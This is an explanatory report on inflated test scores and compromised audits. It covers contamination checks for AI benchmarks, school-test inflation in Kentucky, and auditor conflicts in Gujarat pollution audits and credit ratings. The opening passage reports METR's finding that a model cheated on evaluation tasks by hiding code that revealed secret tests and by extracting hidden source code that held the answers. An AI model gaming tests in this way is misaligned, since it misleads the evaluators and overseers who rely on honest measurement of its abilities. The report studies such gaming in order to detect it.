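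METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task rules out. It detected more of this from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

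| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The attempts are the same in every row, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. Few of the tasks are very long, so reclassifying the attempts on them moves the curve a lot.

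None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, when it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting it as success gives a stolen answer the same credit as one the model worked out. Leaving the attempts out inflates the result if the model mostly cheated on tasks it could not do, because it removes those failures. It also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

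A customer who needs honest work should probably use the 11.3-hour figure, but someone assessing how dangerous the model could be should treat it as a possible underestimate.

A developer should not make this choice after seeing the results, because it could benefit from either a high or a low figure. A high figure impresses customers, while a low one may keep the model below a threshold at which the company has promised stricter safeguards. METR applied its usual rule, published the alternative figures and said that none of the three was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, but this conclusion was less independent than the test because it was based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

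Any such rule can only deal with cheating that the tester detects. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which probably helped METR detect it. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. When time allows, the most informative response is to close the loophole, state the rule clearly in the task and rerun it.

### The proposed LLM Olympiad

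In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose an event that would deal with many of these problems together. It would be modelled on the international school olympiads, where the rules are public but the questions stay secret until the contest. Nobody has yet run such an event for language models.

The organisers would invite outsiders to propose tasks, then choose a set and keep it secret. Like PeerBench, they would publish a digital fingerprint of the files in advance. Developers would then submit a model for the organisers to run or name a fixed version hosted on their own servers. The organisers would test every entry with the same harness, publish the scores, and then release the tasks and code.

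| Part | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tasks, with even the types of task kept secret | Preparing for this particular test | A task may resemble something already on the web |
| Frozen submissions | Tuning a model to the tasks, or entering many versions and reporting the best | A company can change or replace a model on its own servers |
| One harness, run by the organisers | Each team choosing settings that suit its own model | A mistake in the harness affects everyone |
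| Later release | Organisers hiding faulty tasks or marking | Future models may train on the tasks |

TREC and similar contests already hide their test data, but entrants usually know what kind of task to expect. Keeping the kind of task secret too would favour models that are good at many things over systems built for one job.

Using each task only once also makes logging less of a problem, because a company gains little by keeping questions that the organisers are about to publish anyway. The company could still secretly pass the questions to a stronger system. Cruz and Aji suggest repeating a few questions to see whether the answers change during the test, but this would not catch a substitute that answered from the start. They therefore want separate rankings for models that the organisers run and models that stay on a company's servers, and regard the second as weaker evidence.

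Cruz and Aji suggest starting with five to ten tasks of 100 to 500 items each. That is a reasonable number of items but very few kinds of task. If a model's true score varies between kinds of task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over eight randomly chosen kinds has a standard error of about 7 points (20/√8), however many items each task contains. Two well-chosen sets of tasks could easily rank the same models differently, so scores on individual tasks would be more informative than the overall winner.

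They do not estimate the cost, but running the models may be fairly cheap. Their sample rules allow 30 seconds per item, so 5,000 items would take at most about 42 hours per model, even if run one at a time. That limit would exclude the long tasks that METR uses, which would cost far more to run.

Running the test would mainly take people's time. The schedule is 15 to 22 weeks, from the call for tasks to their release. Separate groups would set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report, so that nobody controlled the whole process. If the organisers found a bug in the scoring, they would have to disclose it, fix it and test every entry again. They would also need new tasks every year. In the simplest version, nobody who contributes a task may enter a model in the same round. This could rule out many of the best-qualified task authors, who may well work for the companies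 that want to compete.

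## Checking whether a score is inflated

People often have to judge a score they didn't produce, on a test whose questions have been public for years. They can check it by giving the same test-takers a second test of the same skill, one that nobody has optimised for. If the first score reflects the skill, the second should be about as good. The road tests that revealed Volkswagen's emissions cheating worked this way.

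The second test will nearly always differ from the first in other ways too. It may be harder, cover slightly different material or be taken by a different group of people, and any of these can produce a gap between the scores even if the first was not inflated. Most of the work is therefore finding out how much an honest test-taker's score would change between the two tests.

### Kentucky's school test

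The classic case is KIRIS, a state test that Kentucky introduced in 1992. Pupils mostly wrote out their answers and handed in portfolios, which policymakers hoped would discourage the narrow drilling that multiple-choice tests had encouraged. The state judged each school on its improvement. According to Cunningham's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, teachers in successful schools could receive bonuses of up to $2,500, while a failing school's staff went on probation under a supervisor who could have them fired. Cunningham is a severe critic of the system, but he adds that the state classed only nine schools as failing and that no teacher lost a job this way.

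Scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's state test, rose quickly. In *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, White (1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, and a state spokeswoman said officials were very pleased.

Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron had doubts about the gains in Kentucky's test scores. Their 1998 study for the research organisation RAND, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, compared the gains with results on two outside tests. One was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test that samples pupils in each state and carried no bonuses for Kentucky's teachers. The other was the ACT, a college admissions test.

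| Pupils and subject | Result on KIRIS | Result on the outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading, 1992–94 | Large gain | No matching gain on NAEP |
| Fourth- and eighth-grade mathematics, 1992–94 | Large gains | NAEP gains about a quarter as large |
| High-school reading and mathematics | Large gains | No matching gain on the ACT |
| High-school science | Gain | ACT gain about a fifth as large |

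Even the quarter that did appear in mathematics was typical of other states, so it is weak evidence that KIRIS taught anyone more.

The state designed KIRIS partly to reflect NAEP's frameworks, which weakens the defence that KIRIS measured things NAEP did not. Pupils may also have made less effort on NAEP because nothing depended on it. That could explain low NAEP scores, but it would explain small *gains* only if effort had fallen over the same two years. It also doesn't explain the ACT results, since pupils' college places depended on them. However, pupils who don't plan to go to college have little reason to take the ACT, so it could miss progress among weaker pupils. Both outside tests cast doubt on the KIRIS gains despite having different faults, so inflation is the most likely explanation.

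*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) found that teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge. Teachers could earn a bonus from those gains, so they had little reason to play them down.

Koretz blamed score inflation on predictable tests. He told Education Week (2008) that inflating a score requires some knowledge of this year's test, which past tests usually provide. Teachers can then neglect whatever rarely comes up. In *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005), he argued that matching a test closely to the curriculum is not enough to prevent inflation. A test can only sample a curriculum, and once teachers concentrate on the sample, the score no longer represents students' knowledge of the whole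 curriculum.

### When the second test has problems of its own

Kentucky's later NAEP results show how the second test can mislead. The state's average in fourth-grade reading rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, which seemed to vindicate the reforms. But Lauress Wise pointed out that the share of pupils excluded from the test had risen from 3.9 to 8.9 per cent. Cunningham thinks these exclusions best explain the rise. In his view, schools classified more pupils as needing special help, which made KIRIS easier for them and kept them out of NAEP.

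A rough calculation suggests that the exclusions explain only part of the gain. If the additional 5 per cent of pupils would have scored 40 points below the others, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by about 2 points and cut the gain from 5.9 points to 3.8. With a standard error of 2.1, chance could just about explain the smaller gain. But to remove the gain altogether, the excluded pupils would have had to score about 113 points below the rest, or roughly three standard deviations, which is hard to believe.

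A change in scoring rules can also raise scores. Kentucky's legislature replaced KIRIS in 1998 (Education Week, 2001). KIRIS had given no points for work in the lowest of its four grades. Its successor divided that grade, gave 13 or 26 points for the better work in it, and also raised the points for much of the second-lowest grade. Cunningham says these changes increased schools' ratings. Anyone comparing scores from different years should rule out this explanation before looking for coaching.

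Kentucky was probably an extreme case. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states in which scores on state tests rose more than NAEP scores between 2003 and 2005, by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the national median to about the 53rd percentile. They also list explanations other than inflation, including differences in what the tests measure and imprecision.

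According to Education Week (2011), a report by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found that school accountability programmes had raised achievement by only about 0.08 standard deviations, judged by outside tests such as NAEP. The figure from the 26 states happens to be the same, but it measures how far state test results exceeded outside test results, whereas this one measures the improvement on the outside tests themselves.

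### New photographs for old image tests

Machine-learning researchers later applied the same method to their own benchmarks. By 2019, developers had been tuning image-recognition programs on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new version of each. They drew images from the original sources and, for ImageNet, from a similar period, and reused the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a decade's worth of programs on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

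| Test and program | Original images | New images | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best program | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, an older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best program | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every program did worse, and on ImageNet the loss was equal to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts:

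fall = tuning to the old items + difference between the two sets + luck in drawing the new items

Luck was a small part of the fall, because 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most about one point. The other two parts cannot be separated for a single program, but they should behave differently across many. Later programs came after more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if adaptive overfitting had caused the fall, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. AlexNet, an early program, trailed the best program by 26.4 points on the old images and by 28.2 on the new ones, and the order of the programs hardly changed.

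Recht and colleagues conclude that scores fell because the new images were a little harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet images.

The argument is indirect, since an equal amount of overfitting in every program would also leave their ranking unchanged. But the score of one program that used a method from before the deep-learning boom fell by 11 points, about as much as the newest program's. Years of tuning seem unlikely to have inflated both scores equally.

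A buyer who used ImageNet to pick the better of two programs would have chosen well, but using it to claim that a program recognises 83 per cent of photographs would have produced an error of more than ten points, simply because someone else selected the photographs.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

Language models raised a different worry, because their training data might contain the test itself. OpenAI had published GSM8k, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, in 2021, and by 2024 the best models were scoring over 95 per cent. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote a replacement called GSM1k. They worked for the data firm Scale AI and proceeded as follows:

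1. People wrote 2,108 new problems without help from any language model, matching the number of steps in the originals.
2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The team threw out the problem if the answers differed, which left 1,419.
3. A quality audit reduced these to 1,375.
4. The team dropped more until the answers were about as large as in GSM8k, because models find large numbers harder. This left 1,205.

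Two further checks tested whether the old and new sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Fourteen people working against the clock solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. These results are reassuring but imprecise, since a test with so few people could have missed a substantial difference in difficulty.

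Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8k's publication, and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. These models certainly had not seen the problems, but they were also weak at arithmetic and solved so few problems that their scores could not have fallen much from one set to the other.

Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, which is stronger evidence of inflation than a drop in one model. Leading models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini scored about the same on both sets. Their results are better evidence than those of the two old models that GSM1k was not much harder, but it would be circular to use them to prove that the leading models' scores were not inflated.

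The leading models may not have been trained on the leaked problems, or they may have seen them but also learned enough arithmetic to solve new ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. If this explanation is right, a model that scores as well on a fresh test as on the original has the skill, but its training data may still have included the original test.

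A model's score can drop on new problems even if the model hasn't merely memorised answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model more than 25 times its size.

Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8k. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops in score, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This fits partial memorisation but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Models could also have trained on imitations of GSM8k that did not repeat its wording.

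Scale has sold training data to OpenAI, whose models did well, so an independent repeat would be useful. The team promised to publish its code and to release the problems by June 2025.

### A newer, automatic version

Writing more than 2,000 problems to keep 1,205 is slow. ArxivRoll, the benchmark that turns new research papers into questions, automates the comparison as well. Liang and colleagues define a "rugged score" for the gap between a model's public result P and its private result C. For one pair of tests on the same subject, it is:

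2 × (P − C) / (P + C)

A model that scored 80 per cent on the public test and 40 per cent on the private one would get 0.67, and a model with equal scores would get zero. Liang and colleagues go too far in presenting this as a measure of how much a model cheats. In the private test, models must reorder sentences or fill gaps in research papers, while the public one may require something quite different, such as arithmetic. A model that had never seen either test could easily score 80 and 40.

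Another version of the check compares each model's rank on the public and private tests instead of its percentage. This is safer because a harder private test can lower every model's percentage without changing the ranking. A model could still drop from third to twelfth because it is worse at ordering sentences, not because its public score was inflated. GSM1k gives a clearer answer about arithmetic because it was carefully built to imitate the original test, GSM8K.

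### A worked comparison

Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 500 public items correctly and 74 per cent of 500 fresh ones. The gap is 6 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 2.7 points

The 95 per cent margin is about 5 points either way, so luck alone probably did not cause the gap. This does not establish that contamination added 6 points to the model's score.

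Suppose a model scores 6 points lower on fresh test items than on the public ones. The tester also runs some models that finished training before anyone wrote the public items, and their scores fall by 5 points. These models cannot have memorised the public items, so the fresh items must be harder. That leaves only 1 point of the first model's drop for contamination or overfitting to explain.

The remaining 1 point can't be distinguished from chance. Even if the tester knew the 5-point fall exactly, the 1-point remainder would have a margin of error running from about −4 to +6. If the 5-point figure came from a single clean model of similar ability, that model's sampling error could raise the standard error of the remainder to about 3.7 points. The standard error would be lower if both models tended to miss the same items, but it would have to be about half a point for a 1-point remainder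 to stand out from chance. Reducing it from 3.7 points to that level by adding items would take roughly 28,000 items in each set.

The tester can therefore report that the check found no inflation after accounting for the difference in difficulty, but that it could have missed inflation of several points. This result doesn't justify calling the model either "clean" or contaminated. A customer choosing between two models can avoid the problem by comparing both on the fresh items.

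The clean models should also be about as capable as the one under suspicion. On CIFAR-10 the older method fell by 12.5 points and the best program by 2.9. If someone had used the older method to predict the best program's fall, almost 10 points of real inflation could have gone unnoticed. This is a serious problem in AI, because the models that are certainly clean are usually old and weak. A keeper could plan for it by testing current models on a reserve of unpublished items and saving copies of the downloadable models, so that strong clean models are available when the public items are a few years old.

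Published comparisons often omit even the first step of this calculation. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) reports that only 16 per cent of the 445 AI benchmark studies it reviewed used statistical methods to compare models. Readers who know the number of items can work out a rough standard error themselves.

### Other signs of inflation

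When there is no money for a second test, evidence of inflation has to come from the first. Kentucky's KIRIS test reused some questions from earlier years. Schools with large gains also tended to do unusually well on the reused questions compared with the new ones, which suggests that teachers had coached pupils on old papers. This evidence was less clear than the comparison with outside tests, but it cost almost nothing to collect. The maintainers of an AI benchmark could add a few new items in each round to make the same comparison.

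**Results by date.** A tester can compare a model's results on items published before and after its training data end. In one extreme case, GPT-4 solved all ten older Codeforces problems it was given and none of the ten recent ones. If its ten successes had fallen at random among the twenty problems, the chance of all ten being older problems would be about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the recent problems could have been harder. Testing several models with different cut-off dates would help separate leaked items from differences in difficulty. If leaked items are responsible, each model's results should drop at its own cut-off, whereas harder problems would lower every model's results from the same date.

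**Altered items.** Testers can change the numbers or wording of a public question and check whether a model still answers correctly. This keeps the difficulty fairly constant, and a program can produce as many versions as testers need. Zhang and colleagues point out that these versions cover only a tiny part of the possible problems. A model that has learned the method for one published question may solve every variation on it and still fail a new question.

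**Marker strings.** A benchmark's keeper may put a unique random string in each test file, mainly so that developers can filter the file out of their training data. The string can also reveal a leak. If a model can complete it from the first few characters, the model has almost certainly trained on text that contained it, because a long random string is too hard to guess. That text may have been the test file or only a web page that quoted the string. A model that can't complete the string may still have trained on the questions, because someone may have copied them without the string, or the model may have learned from the file without being able to recite it.

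In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of questions in a published file to check whether a model has seen the file. That order is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favour it than any other. The tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and measures again, many times. If the model had not seen the file, the published order would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all of 99 random shuffles.

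This test gives a valid false-alarm rate and needs no access to the training data. It needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not reveal. It also fails if the file runs from easy questions to hard ones, because a model might assign that order a higher probability even if it had never seen the file. It can miss exposure if the developer shuffled or reworded the questions before training. A positive result shows that the model was exposed to the file, but not that the exposure raised its score.

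**Code review.** Someone discovered Kaggle's best-known cheating case by reading the winner's program. In 2019 PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, held a contest to predict how quickly animals would find a home. The winning team had obtained the true answers for many of the test animals and disguised them in a data file that seemed to hold something else. Their program used the true answers for only some of the animals, which kept the score believable. The private test set could not expose the cheating because the team had answers for private items too.

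Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, discovered the trick months later while helping PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use, and Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020. Running the program on animals listed after the contest would probably have exposed it sooner, since the team could not have collected those answers in advance. A reviewer could also have deleted the extra data file to see how far the score fell. Reading code and deleting files work less well on a large language model, because whatever it has memorised is stored among billions of numbers that nobody can read.

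## Appointing and paying an auditor

Outsiders cannot read a company's code, search its records or sample its waste water unless the company lets them in. They usually get this access through an audit, but in most markets the company also chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the report. An auditor who wants to keep clients therefore gains from being lenient, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. Companies that sponsor drug trials create a similar pressure. But an auditor often reports on something that other people can measure again, so it is possible to count the false reports.

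### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues did this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and sent the report to the factory and the state regulator.

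The court had foreseen the conflict of interest, so auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and a firm could lose its licence for a false report. Regulators, auditors and factories still all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile factory, the most common kind, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers.

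The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system:

1. The research team picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
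4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. The engineers repeated some of those readings too, without warning the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported largely false figures for soot and dust. They put 93 per cent of factories within the legal limit, and 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The pattern resembles the New York exam marks that clustered at the pass mark. Factories cleaning up just enough to comply would not explain the auditors' results, because the engineers' readings would then have clustered just below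 the limit too.

The table gives approximate figures for all the pollutants together.

| Share of readings within the limit | Factory hired the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| According to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Excess in the auditor's figure | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. For soot and dust, assigned auditors still put 39 per cent of factories in the band just below the limit, while the engineers put 14 per cent there.

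Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported 18 percentage points fewer compliant readings at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. The difference between the systems therefore cannot be due only to more honest firms volunteering for the new one. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the engineers' reading from the auditor's, found a difference in the same direction for these firms but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

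About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the improvement was in the waste water, with little change in the smoke. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

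The improvement seems to have come from the dirtiest factories, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened closure or cut off the power when a factory was slightly over a limit, but did so more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an honest audit. The estimated average fall also depends on a few very high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings are genuine because the factories had long records of violations.

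The reform's estimated cost is about $1,300 per factory and its estimated benefit is about $7,300, but both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which parts of the package worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. With only 473 factories, the researchers could not test the parts separately.

They argue that the parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee does not cover them. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the factory. Checks are less effective while factories can still choose their auditors, because a lenient auditor wins clients.

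There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the repeat checks. When the bonus began in the second year, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, with no similar jump at the other factories. The timing suggests that the bonus worked, but the researchers also showed auditors how their first-year readings would have scored, which might have made them more careful even without the money. The repeat checks may also have had an effect. Audit firms working under the old system reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked one of their clients, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

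Audit firms working under both systems reported more leniently at factories that had hired them, although they had the extra income whichever factory they visited. The extra income therefore did not make firms honest in general.

Anyone copying the bonus should look closely at its formula. For each pollutant, d is the auditor's reading minus the engineers', divided by the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. The score is:

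½ × (average d for water pollutants + average d for air pollutants)

A perfect auditor scores zero, but so can one who reports one water pollutant far too high and another far too low, because the two errors cancel out. Averaging the absolute errors would prevent this.

The test also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors, which would have required someone to check the engineers too.

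### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers from AAA downwards on how likely they are to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds, at about the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share a rating without paying. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different customers.

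Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used this gap to test whether the payer affects the rating. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Comparing the agencies bond by bond rules out a general improvement in companies' finances as the explanation, because that would have raised both sets of ratings.

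The rise averaged only about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because they probably brought in larger fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

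Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies that charged investors. The suggested reason is that companies share more information with an agency they pay. The riskier companies whose ratings rose may have had the most to gain from both leniency and the chance to explain their circumstances to the agency.

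If the audited company no longer chooses its auditor, the contract or the law has to guarantee the auditor access. In Gujarat, an unwelcome auditor could still sample the waste water, but an auditor who depends on documents and interviews may learn much less from a company that did not choose them.

An agency's own shareholders can add to the pressure. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* that Moody's ratings became more favourable to issuers than S&P's after Moody's went public in 2000, particularly for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. They found little sign that the higher ratings were more informative, so the more charitable explanation for the 1970s fits this case poorly.

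### Competition between rating agencies

Politicians and regulators have often proposed more competition to improve the quality of credit ratings. The growth of a third agency, Fitch, provided a test. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings in these industries as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When the comparison followed the same companies over time, the figure was about one in nine.

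The ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one estimate, where Fitch had a small market share, companies with S&P's "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with its safer "investment" grades. Where Fitch had a large share, the speculative-grade companies were only 2.2 times as likely to default.

Figures from companies' accounts predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as in others, which counts against the explanation that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict. Companies also could not easily have shopped around for the most favourable rating, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all public corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

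Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely reason. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a bad reputation, and a new competitor reduces those future profits. They cite earlier research in which concern for reputation seemed to outweigh the conflict of interest, but most of that research covers years when Fitch was still small.

The result is disputed, and the American evidence as a whole is ambiguous. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of Fitch's market share in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* Ratings of insurance companies seem to have improved when S&P began competing with the one established agency. Competition might help if the people who rely on a report choose who writes it, but there is little reason to expect the most accurate auditor to win when the subject of the report chooses.

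### Company auditors after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large fees from it as a consultant. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, added detailed rules in 2003. Together they made four main changes for companies listed on the stock market:

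- **Banned services.** An audit firm may not keep an audit client's books, design its financial computer systems or run its internal audit, among other things.
- **Partner rotation.** The partner in charge of an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to colleagues after five years. The firm itself can stay.
- **An audit committee.** A committee of independent directors appoints, pays and oversees the auditor, taking this power away from the managers who prepare the accounts.
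- **A public inspector.** A new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work, investigates them and can fine them.

Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not. Companies also still pay their own auditors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

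It is hard to tell how much these rules improved audits. They applied to nearly all listed companies at about the same time, so there is no good comparison group, and they came just after scandals that had probably frightened auditors into taking more care anyway. Researchers have also disagreed about whether consulting fees made audits worse. Evidence from pollution audits and credit ratings gives some idea of what to expect from each rule, although these markets differ from accounting.

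Rotating auditors seems to be a weak safeguard by itself. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at each factory, which is stricter than the American rule, yet almost 30 per cent of readings were falsely reported as compliant. A firm that has to leave one client still wants a reputation among future clients for being easy to work with. But long relationships do seem to carry a risk. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies that had been with a rating agency longer had better ratings than similar companies, but did not default less often. Investors seem to have noticed, since they paid less for these companies' bonds.

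An audit committee is less involved in preparing the accounts than managers are, but its members may not want bad news either. Becker and Milbourn point out that investors who already own a bond may prefer a flattering rating. The committee represents shareholders, and those who plan to sell soon have the same reason to prefer flattering accounts.

The evidence from Gujarat gives more support to inspection, since repeat checks were part of the package that worked there. But the engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution again, while inspectors of company audits mainly review the auditor's files. Reviewing files can reveal that an auditor skipped a step, but it is less likely to reveal that a careful record is false.

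### Choices for whoever commissions an audit

Someone who would be harmed by a wrong report, such as a regulator or a large customer, should choose the auditor. Drawing at random from a list of qualified firms also prevents them from competing on leniency. Gujarat had dozens of firms to draw from. In a field with only three, the draw matters less, and the audited company may have fair objections to one of them, for example because it also works for a competitor. The company could be allowed to reject one firm, provided the reasons are published.

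The audited company can pay for the audit as long as it cannot withhold the money. A levy on all the companies in an industry can fund a pool like Gujarat's. Charging the report's users avoids the conflict of interest that arises when the audited company pays, but may create another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations stop many investors from holding bonds with poor ratings, or make it expensive, so investors who wanted those yields had a reason to welcome generous ratings.

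**A fixed or variable fee.** The commissioner should fix the fee before the work begins, set it high enough for the work to be done properly, and treat a much lower bid as a warning. The fee must not depend on the verdict. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay them upfront, which makes it harder for an issuer to reward a good rating and refuse to pay for a bad one. A bonus for accuracy is safe only if someone can independently establish whether the auditor was right. Otherwise it may reward auditors for agreeing with whoever grades them.

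**Repeat checks.** Suppose an auditor gains b from a false report, and loses L if a check exposes it. If the commissioner checks a share q of reports at random, and a check always detects a false one, cheating does not pay when:

q × L > b

If 20 per cent of reports are checked, the loss from being caught has to be more than five times the gain from cheating to deter an auditor. If a dishonest auditor in Gujarat had risked losing only the 17,500-rupee difference between the highest and lowest fees, a bribe of more than 3,500 rupees would have been worth taking. The threat of losing future work probably mattered too. Checks work better against auditors who cheat repeatedly, since one who files ten false reports has an 89 per cent chance of having at least one checked.

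**Length of appointment.** A new auditor needs time to understand a complicated organisation, and Duflo and colleagues suggest appointments of more than a year where this is expensive. A single fixed term of perhaps three to five years would give the auditor that time without the prospect of renewal. The company should not be able to end the term early without the commissioner's consent, or to offer the auditor consulting work soon after the term ends.

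**Liability.** Auditors have a reason to be careful if people who rely on a negligent report can claim compensation from them. A contract between the auditor and the company may give nobody else that right, so it should name the regulator or customers who will rely on the report. Unlimited liability could drive away small firms, or lead auditors to qualify every finding until the report is useless. Capping liability at several times the fee, except for deliberate falsehood, is a reasonable compromise.

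**The right to publish.** A company that can suppress a report can commission several audits and release only the most favourable. The contract should therefore set the terms of publication before anyone knows the result. The auditor should send the full report to the company and the commissioner at the same time. The company can then have a few weeks to correct errors and ask for trade secrets to be removed, with the commissioner deciding any dispute. If either side ends the audit early, the auditor should be free to publish that fact and the reason.

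## Third-party audits of AI developers

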